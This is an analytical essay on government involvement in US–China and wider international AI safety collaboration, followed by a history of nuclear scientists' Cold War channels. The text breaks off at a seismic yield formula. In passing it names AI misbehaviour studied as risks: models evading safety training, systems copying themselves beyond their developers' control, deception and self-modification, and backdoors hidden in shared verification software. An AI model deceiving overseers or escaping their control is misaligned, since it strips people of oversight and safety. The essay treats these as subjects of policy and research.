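# Government involvement in international AI safety collaboration: whether it does harm, and which forms work

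## The claim and the roles a state can play

AI safety is the research and practice meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Researchers in different countries attend the same conferences, write papers together and test the same models, even when their governments are rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than those of any other two countries. Governments got involved later, and AI reached the agenda of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents only in 2023. Since then, states have hosted conferences on AI safety, paid for research, ordered reports, negotiated with each other and tested models themselves. Opinions differ on whether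 their involvement has improved the work.

A small example shows why people disagree about whether government involvement helps or harms collaboration. Two AI researchers from rival countries want to compare their findings on how models evade safety training, and a ministry in one of the countries offers a hall, hotel rooms and air fares. With the ministry's support, the foreign researcher may get a visa more easily, and somebody with power may read the results. But the ministry may also choose who else comes, and the foreign researcher may say less with an official present.

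### Three versions of the claim

Someone who distrusts the ministry's offer could mean that government involvement always harms such work, that it usually does, or that it harms work between rivals unless certain conditions hold, such as the agenda staying technical or both sides fearing the risk under discussion. People blur these claims in conversation, but evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

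One clear counterexample would disprove the claim that government involvement always harms international AI safety collaboration, however many other cases failed. The joint testing exercise of the American and British AI safety institutes is an obvious candidate. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, so the exercise would not have happened without governments. But the United States and Britain are allies, and a success between allies is little evidence of what would happen between rivals.

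"Usually" is a claim about frequency, so testing it requires comparing channels that involve a government with similar channels that do not. A channel here is any repeated or lasting way for people in different countries to exchange knowledge, such as a conference series, a dialogue, a joint test or a hotline. The comparison is difficult because governments tend to step in when a subject is sensitive, which is also when talks are likely to fail. Official talks might therefore have a poor record because of the subject rather than the officials. There is also no clean control group, since a state that stays away from a meeting still issues the visas and writes the export rules. A handful of cases can show how harm comes about, but not how often. The conditional claim requires a different comparison, between government-backed channels in which the proposed condition held and those in which it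 did not.

Nobody seems to argue in print that government involvement always does harm. The closest to an argument that it usually does is Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), which argues that state-led efforts "cannot escape politicization" even when states share a goal, and that exchanges led by scientists can remove some of the politics. But it concedes that scientific venues are also open to political influence, and that their worth depends on whether their findings reach policy. Its leading example of a scientist-led exchange, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, fits the argument poorly because a British government department led the effort. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) focus on meetings without official representatives, but only for dialogues on catastrophic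 risks from systems that do not do what their makers intend, and they expect other kinds of dialogue to be useful as well. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, describes a prevailing assumption in the United States that cooperation with Beijing on the risks of the most advanced AI is impossible. That pessimism is about China, and it could apply just as well to a dialogue without government involvement.

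Most writers on the subject accept some form of the conditional claim but disagree about the conditions. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want official talks to be a regular exchange among technical experts from government agencies, with no bargaining and with export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. He would therefore limit any dialogue to safety while Washington tightens its controls on AI chips. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes a formal agreement, arguing that one would constrain whoever honours it and reward whoever cheats, as the Soviet Union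 did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would limit talks to the most extreme risks. Issues in Science and Technology's *Finding Safe Zones for Science* sorts research by political risk and concludes that the riskier areas, where the gains may be large, need active political management, which means more government involvement.

Some of these conditions conflict. McGuire wants to pressure Beijing now so that it will accept a serious agreement later, while the R Street Institute wants no binding agreement at all.

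### Six roles

"Government involvement" covers very different acts. A state can be a *host*, providing the venue and usually the invitations. The British institute did this for a conference on frontier AI safety frameworks, which are documents that set out how developers will manage the risks of their most advanced models. A state can also be a *funder*. The central Chinese government and the city of Beijing fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Guest and colleagues counted among the leading developers of advanced models, so state money may support an academy scientist's participation in a meeting that no official attends. Or a state can be a *commissioner*, ordering a piece of work and leaving the writing to experts, as Britain did with the scientific report, to which 30 countries contributed.

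A state acting as a *negotiator* sends officials to reach an understanding with another state. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). One acting as a *technical worker* has its own staff do the scientific work, as the American and British institutes did in their joint tests.

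The *gatekeeper* decides who may travel, publish, attend, receive funds or use a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order to the American developer Anthropic, restricting foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July, MacCarthy and Schonander write, the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Unlike the other roles, gatekeeping applies to people whether or not they accept it, so a researcher who turns down a ministry's money is still subject to visa decisions.

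One ministry often plays several of these roles at once. This matters because a host that also controls the border can keep invited participants out of the country, which a university host cannot do.

### Tracks, and degrees of working together

Diplomats have an older set of terms that classifies talks by who takes part. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) defines track 1 as official talks between governments, track 1.5 as talks that mix private experts with officials who attend in an unofficial capacity, and track 2 as talks with no government participants. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* gives an example of each. Most negotiations at the United Nations are track 1. The China–US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which ran from 2004 to 2019, was track 1.5 because it brought serving officials and military officers together with retired officials and think-tank experts.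 The Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of track 2 discussions that became track 1 negotiations.

A track label doesn't show who paid for a meeting, who chose the guests or what the participants may say at home. Guest and colleagues expect people from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government than their American counterparts have to theirs, even at track 2 meetings. They think these ties may limit what the Chinese participants can say and affect how others interpret them. Meetings without officials don't necessarily attract technical researchers either. According to China-US Focus, most participants in recent track 2 dialogues on AI have been foreign-policy and military professionals.

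Talks also differ in how closely the parties work together. Bucknall and colleagues use *coordination* for parties that acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and *collaboration* for parties that pursue shared goals jointly. *Cooperation* covers both. Their example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses but undertook no joint effort to act on it. Their example of collaboration is the US–UK testing exercise. Bucknall and colleagues admit that scholars have not settled on how to use these words, but the distinction is useful between rivals because parallel work exposes less than joint work. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a form of coordination when they call for "parallel" discussions, in which neither side makes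 its own precautions depend on the other's.

### The case against and the case for

People who want governments kept out can point to several problems. Officials bring their country's other disputes with them. When American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted to politics and trade. People are also more guarded in front of officials, and USIP finds that talks without them are sometimes more open and more likely to break an impasse. States exclude other states. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 without China, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) criticizes bilateral deals and regional blocs for narrowing multilateral cooperation. Government suspicion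 can make ordinary contact look like disloyalty or spying. In the South China Morning Post's *US, China can work together on AI despite the barriers* (2024), a former CIA official described American academics as "very gun-shy" of working with China, and Scientific American's *Broken U.S.-China Science Cooperation Needs Repair, Not Persecution* blames the US Justice Department for shattering collaborations in fields from physics to cancer research. Official channels can also close when relations worsen. After Geneva, there was no further meeting before Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks. In March 2026, while official cooperation was still frozen, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

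The opposing argument is that states can supply what researchers lack. Some projects cost more than any one party will pay, which is why rival powers share the bill for the experimental fusion reactor ITER, though it is still nine years behind schedule. Scientists also need legal permission to work together. When the US–China science agreement of 1979 came close to lapsing, more than 1,000 American scientists endorsed a letter asking the US government to keep it. The two governments renewed it in December 2024. The new version requires reciprocity, provides closer oversight of project data and has a binding way of settling disputes, and Simon and Wagner (2025) see in it the beginnings of a safer framework for joint research. States can also provide access. Testing whether a model could help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon involves sensitive information, some of which governments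 hold, and a state that can restrict access to a model can also grant it to testers. Lastly, scientists who agree on a danger cannot order anyone to act on it. USIP's experts hold that unofficial talks nearly always reach a point where governments must take over, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes that governments draw on outside experts but keep the decisions for themselves.

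A government that can permit a collaboration can also forbid it, and officials are careful about giving their agreement because it carries authority. Much therefore depends on whether rival governments want the same thing badly enough to use that power well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) maintains that even competitors gain from sharing certain safety research, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman says the official US–China dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and he names the general state of the relationship as one of its main obstacles.

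### What to ask of each case

A conference and a hotline have little in common, but the same six questions fit both.

- What did the state control? A ministry that pays for the hall has less hold over a meeting than one that also picks the guests and approves the closing statement.
- Could the experts speak and write freely? It helps to know who had the last word on any published text, and whether participants could disagree with their own government without paying for it.
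- Who was shut out, and by whom? Organisers, visa offices, sanctions lists and cautious employers can all keep a person away, and only some of these are arms of the state.
- Was sensitive knowledge at risk? Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, separate two dangers: that talks spread know-how for building more powerful systems, and that they reveal, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's systems already are.
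- Did the channel survive a political change, such as a new administration or a trade dispute? A channel that has only known good relations has not yet faced the test.
- Did anyone's conduct change?

The question about conduct is the hardest to answer, because governments announce agreements more readily than they show what they changed afterwards. In 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. In November 2026 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had gone further and agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Evidence of changed conduct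 would be an order, a budget or a weapons design that one of the two militaries altered as a result.

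## What rival states could gain and lose by sharing safety research

A government that gives safety research to a rival does so mainly to protect itself. If an AI system built in Shanghai can do damage in Chicago, Americans are better off when its makers know how to control it. But the research may also help those makers build stronger systems. How the benefit compares with the risk depends on the kind of research, and can change when officials get involved.

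### Interests that rivals share

The clearest case for sharing is research that prevents accidents. An AI system that copied itself beyond its developers' control could spread to computers in any country, so a state that found a reliable way to prevent this would be safer if every serious developer used it. Bucknall and colleagues give this example, but add that the technique must not reveal commercial or military secrets. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its locks against unauthorised nuclear detonation.

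Terrorists and criminals threaten rival governments alike, and a stolen model works as well in one country as in another. The thief needs only the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) point out in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that criminal groups have already stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government developed. Someone who steals a cyberweapon's code doesn't have to build anything, as the thief of a missile design would. The United States and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, so their rivalry has not ruled out joint action against criminals.

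Misunderstanding is a separate danger. Stafford and colleagues describe an AI system that analyses intelligence for a government, wrongly concludes that an attack is coming and recommends striking first. If both sides rely on such systems, the systems could trigger each other, much as automated trading programs have caused sudden stock market crashes. Each government therefore benefits if the other can tell a malfunction from an attack. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in 2026 serves that purpose. Research can help too. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries work out a common definition of an AI incident so that their monitoring systems are compatible.

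Rivals can also save money by sharing. Two countries that each need a way to detect deception by a model can pay for the work twice or pool it. But if everyone can use the result, each developer or state has a reason to let others pay. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues analyse this problem in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, using the economist's idea of a public good, which one party can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can exclude anyone. A developer bears the whole cost of its safety work while the benefit spreads to the rest of the world, so developers and states together do less of it than all of them would want. A state that is rich enough and has enough to lose may pay anyway. Blomquist and colleagues, who include Western and Chinese researchers, think a great power might contribute to AI safety for its own reasons while guarding its technological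 lead. They add that great powers acting without coordination could still speed up the race between them.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

An interest has little effect on policy until a government recognises it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find out which AI risks both countries recognise. They worked in the original languages, taking government texts from two existing collections and adding company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Most of the documents dated from 2023 or later, and they stopped collecting in April 2024. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know how each country describes its priorities to a domestic audience.

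They went through the documents line by line, marked 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, and graded the overlap on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence showed different understandings or emphases.

The overlap on risks was strong for systems that tell users too little about how they work and for systems that perform unreliably. It was moderate for failures in unusual conditions, bias, models whose workings nobody can explain, dangerous capabilities and weak cybersecurity. It was weak only for privacy. There was less agreement on remedies. The overlap was strong for using AI to improve safety and for consulting many kinds of stakeholders, neither of which commits a government to much. It was moderate for testing, outside audits, watermarks and registering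 powerful models, and weak for liability, disclosure and formal risk assessments.

The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities does not show a difference in approach that would matter in any joint work. Both sides mention chemical weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was concerned with how much a model adds to what a would-be weapon maker could do with the internet alone. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested models on hazardous chemicals as a matter of "content security", in the same category as gambling and pornography. Such a test shows whether a chatbot produces forbidden text, which is a poor guide to whether someone using it could make the weapon. Chinese regulators also seem undecided about whether to address these weapons. TC260, the country's main committee for cybersecurity standards,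 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft of its generative AI rules but removed the mention from a later draft.

Much of the American half of the comparison is now out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive branch documents, chiefly Biden's order, which President Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that some American aims have outlasted changes of president, including influencing global standards and restricting China's access to advanced chips, as has a limited willingness to talk to Beijing. They also warn that common ground doesn't show where a dialogue would be most valuable.

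Their study has little on the most extreme risks, such as a system that escapes human control, because they found only some evidence of Chinese concern about these and much more on the American side. Wasil and Durgin (2024) looked for such concern in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", did something similar for the United States, and collected public statements by officials, senior academics and company experts. They found scientists at Peking University who expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to be catastrophic by default, and a TC260 requirement that companies watch for models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The American statements included Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that highly autonomous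 systems could be misused or make catastrophic mistakes.

Wasil and Durgin chose statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say their search was not systematic. Their collection therefore shows that influential people in both China and the United States have voiced these fears, but not how common the fears are or whether they affect decisions. It also includes China's TC260 rules, which list content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system among the main security risks of AI, a concern with no American counterpart. Chinese and American officials who call for "AI safety" may thus mean partly different things.

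Rival states that agree about the dangers of AI can also disagree about who should deal with them. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, lists disagreement over the role of the United Nations among the main obstacles to cooperation. China wants the UN at the centre. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. Two governments can exchange research despite this disagreement, but setting up a joint institution would be much harder.

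### What sharing can cost

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of cooperating on safety. The research may make AI systems more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It may strengthen the rival in particular. It may expose secrets about things other than AI. For example, a joint study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Finally, a partner with bad intentions may abuse its access, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

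Safety and capability are hard to separate because the same technique often improves both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Developers use it to make models behave acceptably, but it also makes them perform better. A state that shares such a technique can't be sure whether its rival wants it for safety or for capability.

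Bucknall and colleagues checked four areas of research against these risks. *Verification* means technical ways of checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. *Protocols* are written procedures and standards. *Infrastructure* covers the computing power and software that researchers use, and *evaluations* test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposure of secrets | Sabotage or abuse |
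|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, though some methods could reveal unknown properties of a system | Avoidable if the parties check only claims they both know | Inspectors may see hardware and security arrangements | A hidden backdoor could let a party fake compliance |
| Protocols | Low, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No access to AI systems, but states may bend standards to their advantage |
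| Infrastructure | Possible, since general tools also speed up other AI work | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible when it builds on national facilities | High, through misuse of computing power or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly, though developers may chase high scores | Serious for methods that draw out a model's full ability | Serious for cyberattack tests, low for tests of bias | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint tests on real models |

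Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification is easier because it confirms or refutes a claim already made. Finding out what data went into a rival's model would be valuable intelligence, but checking the rival's statement that it used a particular set of data teaches the checker much less. A state is also more likely to trust a monitoring method that it helped to design. The tools could still contain a backdoor, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

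Protocols are one of the two areas where leakage is least likely, because they mostly put into words what all the parties know. Rivals can agree on how much risk is too much, or on what a developer should do when a model crosses that line, without giving each other access to any system. But protocols are also the area that politics can most easily distort. Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments could take over the process at the expense of scientific rigour, and note that states and companies have long used standards bodies to favour their own industries. They cite Chinese actors' use of telecommunications standards as an example, though they call such misuse the exception.

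Evaluations are harder to share because a good test has to bring out a model's full abilities. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their systems. A tester who shared a discovery like that with a rival would help the rival improve its models. Infrastructure is even harder to limit to safety work, since a computer cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that rivals should avoid either area. Some testing software reveals little about anyone's systems, and a test for false or biased answers exposes no military secrets.

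This verdict conflicts less than it may seem with the first recommendation of Siddiqui and colleagues, who want the American and Chinese governments to discuss how to evaluate models for capabilities that affect national security. Two governments can agree on something closer to a protocol, under which every developer should test whether its models can help make biological weapons, and a given result should stop a release. They would not have to exchange the test questions or the techniques that bring out a model's full ability.

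### A worked example

A state can gain by sharing a safety method with a rival even if it gets nothing in return. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's AI system has a 4% chance each year of causing an accident that does 1,000 units of damage to the state next door. That state's expected loss is 40 units a year. If it shares a safety method that cuts the chance to 3%, its expected loss falls to 30, a gain of 10 units a year. But the rival may also learn things about building powerful AI. If the sharer loses 6 units a year as a result, it is still 4 units better off. If it loses 15, it ends up 5 units worse off and should keep the method to itself.

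Government officials can vet the participants and remove sensitive details. Suppose sharing brings a benefit of 10 units, and officials reduce the harm from leakage from 15 to 7. Sharing then produces a net gain of 3. But official involvement attracts attention, and ministers may suffer politically for appearing to help a rival. If that political harm is 5, the gain of 3 becomes a loss of 2. Involving officials is also less useful when leakage would do only 6 units of harm without them. If they reduce that harm to 4 but add the same political harm of 5, the net gain falls from 4 to 1.

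On these terms a government's presence helps only when it saves more in leakage than it costs in politics, which is likelier for sensitive research than for research that scientists could publish anyway. There is another term to consider, because the method does no good unless the rival's developers use it. The condition for sharing can be written as

q × (p₀ − p₁) × L > K + C

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident without and with the method, L is the loss from an accident, q is the chance that the rival adopts the method, K is the cost of leakage and C is the political cost. If q is only one half, the benefit in the example falls from 10 to 5 and no longer covers even the smaller leakage of 6. A government that can order its developers to adopt the method might raise q to 0.9, which makes the benefit 9. With the leakage at 6, sharing is then worthwhile as long as the political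 price stays below 3. Scientists meeting on their own can't issue such an order.

Nobody can measure leakage or the chance of an accident this precisely, so two careful officials could put different numbers into the formula and reach opposite conclusions. The formula also assumes that the rival will behave the same once its technology is safer.

### How a rival may respond to safer technology

States with safer technology may take more risks, just as drivers with better brakes sometimes drive faster. Stafford and colleagues study this with a mathematical model in which two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In every period, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version, or deploy a more capable one. Deploying the more capable version improves a state's odds of winning, but it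 also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

Making the technology safer then lowers the risk of any given version, but it also makes the more capable versions more tempting. Suppose the cautious version has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the fast version 8%, and that shared research cuts the fast version's risk to 5%. For a state already using the fast version, the risk falls from 8% to 5%. But a state using the cautious version may now decide that the fast one is worth the danger, a response economists call risk compensation, and its risk then rises from 2% to 5%.

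It follows that safety research is more likely to reduce the total risk between bitter enemies than between mild rivals. Bitter enemies are already more inclined to use the riskiest version, so they have less room to become more reckless. Mild rivals wait until a riskier version has become much safer, so improvements can still lead them to switch to it at a stage when bitter enemies have already done so. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the total risk in either case, but that level is higher for mild rivals. In the model, hostility itself either raises the chance of disaster or has no effect on it.

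In the model, leakage is also not always a loss. When the states are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, that state is tempted to cut corners because it can't win otherwise, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When hostility is moderate, or the state behind has little chance of winning, the risk is lower if the gap stays open. Even when letting the other state catch up would reduce the risk, the leading government may refuse, because it cares about winning as well as avoiding disaster.

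Talks can also leak how advanced a country's systems are. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models what happens when rivals learn this about each other. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, and accurate information can correct this. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but they may cut safety drastically to win if they learn that they are close. On balance, the model favours openness over each side knowing only its own position, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory, which is what some people expect of the race for the most advanced AI.

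A bargain might avoid some of these problems. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because both sides do better by keeping it than by breaking it. This partly answers the worry that any formal agreement would reward whoever cheats. But when the prize for winning is large, whether the rivals can avoid a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

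All three models treat a state as a single player with fixed aims, whereas competing companies build most advanced AI. Stafford and colleagues also describe their paper as preliminary. A government can't determine from these models whether to share a particular method, but they give it a reason to ask what its rival is currently deploying and whether the method would tempt the rival to go further.

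### Whether Beijing means what it says

Many people who doubt that sharing safety research is worthwhile also doubt that Beijing would use it for safety. Lao Mein, a Chinese contributor to LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss the risks of AI, gave an early and blunt version of this view in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023). Some readers had taken a Chinese AI guideline as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit AI, but Lao Mein dismissed the guideline as "a PR statement". He argued that rules for domestic AI services show only a wish for stability at home, just as regulating nuclear power plants doesn't show a willingness to give up nuclear weapons. He added that Chinese scientists know what to write to get published in the West, so a line about safety in a paper proves little.

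A month later, in *AI Safety in China* (2023), he estimated that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, and that fewer than 10 of them did technical work on making AI systems follow human intentions. He wrote that China would not accept second place in a technology that could change the world, and would want superiority as a condition of any treaty. In the discussion that followed, he imagined that if Chinese experts thought the danger was a Western delusion, Beijing might extract concessions, break the agreement in secret and perhaps use American safety research to build stronger systems.

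Other users objected that Lao Mein had offered almost no evidence, and one thought that domestic regulation of a dangerous technology did count as a signal. Another suggested that American restrictions on technology exports explained Chinese distrust better than any national refusal to come second. Lao Mein conceded that the Chinese government was hard to predict and might agree to a disarmament treaty within six months.

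His description of the field is now out of date. *Nathan Goes to China*, a 2026 podcast page from The Cognitive Revolution, cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese safety papers rise from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Paper counts don't measure quality or the government's intentions, but a field with fewer than 10 technical researchers could not have produced that many. Official texts have changed too. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that a new framework from China's most influential AI standards body shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. In October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law, promising in the same article both stronger monitoring of AI risks and support for AI research and computing power.

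*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), an article for AI Frontiers, is the fullest attempt to weigh the evidence on that question. It reports that in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that closely followed those made in Seoul that year by developers from several countries. But DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the Chinese commitments in 2025, and none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments has fulfilled them. Compliance is also patchy among companies elsewhere, so these failures don't clearly distinguish Chinese companies from their competitors.

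The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, is similarly mixed. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Its founding document calls for cooperation against terrorist misuse of AI and for early-warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe. But when Elmgren and colleagues wrote about it, it had no dedicated staff or budget and no website in Chinese. They describe it as mainly a voice for China in international discussions and conclude that Chinese policy puts development and economic growth ahead of safety at the frontier. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical, stressing that the Communist Party's aim of national strength through AI severely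 constrains what companies and scientists can do.

None of this refutes Lao Mein's claim that China wants to win. The United States also wants to win, and Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it official policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. A state can want to win and still want to keep its models from escaping. Lao Mein was mostly arguing against a treaty that would limit AI. Beijing would have to give something up under such a treaty, whereas in an exchange of safety methods it would only have to use what it receives. His fear that Beijing would use safety research for other purposes applies most to techniques that bring out a model's full ability, and much less to a reporting standard.

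At least one Chinese laboratory has used a foreign safety tool as its makers intended. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published tests of Chinese and foreign models for risks including strategic deception and help with weapons, subjects that Chinese researchers had mostly neglected until then. The laboratory ran its evaluations with Inspect, software developed by the British government's AI safety institute.

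## Nuclear scientists' channels in the Cold War and after

AI safety exchanges between rival states are only a few years old, so nobody knows how well they will last. Exchanges between nuclear scientists have a much longer record. From 1957, American and Soviet researchers, and later Chinese ones, met at conferences, set up instruments near a rival's test site and toured each other's laboratories while their governments prepared for nuclear war. Governments were involved in all of these exchanges, though sometimes on only one side.

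### The Pugwash conferences

In July 1957, 22 scientists met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting in a manifesto two years earlier. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, an account on the Nobel Prize website, lists seven Americans, three Soviet scientists and one from China among the participants. The series of conferences named after the village still continues, and it shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

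Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for the first Pugwash meeting. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, records that he funded three conferences in Canada and substantially supported one in Austria in 1958. His brash public activities worried some of the scientists, and in October 1960 three of them published a letter about his funding in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, the leaders deliberately separated him from the conferences and credited him in their official history only with money and logistics. Private funding had caused political trouble, and for years afterwards the organisers were often close to insolvency.

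The Pugwash conferences were private only in the West. Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, a precedent that Guest and colleagues cite for AI dialogues with China. In Czechoslovakia, Communist Party control made independent participation impossible, according to a review of recent historical work published by ISSF, an online forum on international security. Pugwash drew suspicion even though Western governments were kept out. Western critics called it a Communist front, while Soviet hawks thought it served Western imperialism, according to the same review. Staff of a US Senate subcommittee on internal security wrote a report on Pugwash.

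But a Soviet scientist with access to ministers could tell them what he had heard, while a more independent colleague could not. According to the Nobel account, ideas from Pugwash quickly reached policymakers because many participants advised governments or held high office before or after taking part. Historians have often treated the conferences as a link between the atomic scientists' campaigns of the late 1940s and the arms control agreements of the 1960s and 1970s.

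Other scholars are more cautious about the scientists' influence. *Science, (anti-)communism and diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) collects studies that emphasise how hard it was for the scientists to influence states. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) introduces studies of six countries and finds that scientists' engagement followed national patterns, so Pugwash had no single relationship with governments. *Pugwash in the 21st Century* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025) refers to its "modest impact on world politics". The influence is hard to measure because the people who argued for a treaty at Pugwash often argued for it in government offices too, and a minister they persuaded might have agreed without any conference.

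### How seismologists helped with a test ban

A nuclear test ban was an obvious subject for scientists, because much of the political argument was about whether a country could test in secret, which is a technical question. Explosions in the air spread radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground test may release almost none, so outsiders have to rely on its seismic waves.

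A seismologist first has to pick out the seismic waves from the background trembling of the ground, then compare when they reach several stations to work out where they started. The next step is to rule out an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. As a result, an explosion usually produces weaker slow waves along the surface than an earthquake with equally strong fast waves through the interior. The size of the waves also gives an estimate of the explosion's yield, its energy measured in tons of TNT. A country needs only to detect, locate and identify explosions to police a total ban, but it also needs a good estimate of yield to police a limit on their size.

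Governments convened the first serious attempt to agree on how to monitor a test ban. In July and August 1958, experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva and concluded that roughly 170 land stations and ten ships could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, with inspectors visiting the sites of suspicious tremors. Treaty negotiations began that October. But new American underground tests then suggested that explosions made weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes would be hard to tell from tests. The United States wanted to revise the findings, but the Soviet Union regarded them as settled and suspected an excuse. The experts' official status had allowed their report to start negotiations, but it also made a correction to the science look like a retreat from a diplomatic position.

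The treaty that the powers signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left underground tests free, and a Soviet participant in the next round of talks recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that such testing continued intensively. Those talks dealt with limits on yield, and the treaty of 1974 set the limit for weapons tests at 150 kilotons. Estimates of yield therefore became politically important. Seismologists use a formula of the form

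m = a + b log₁₀ Y

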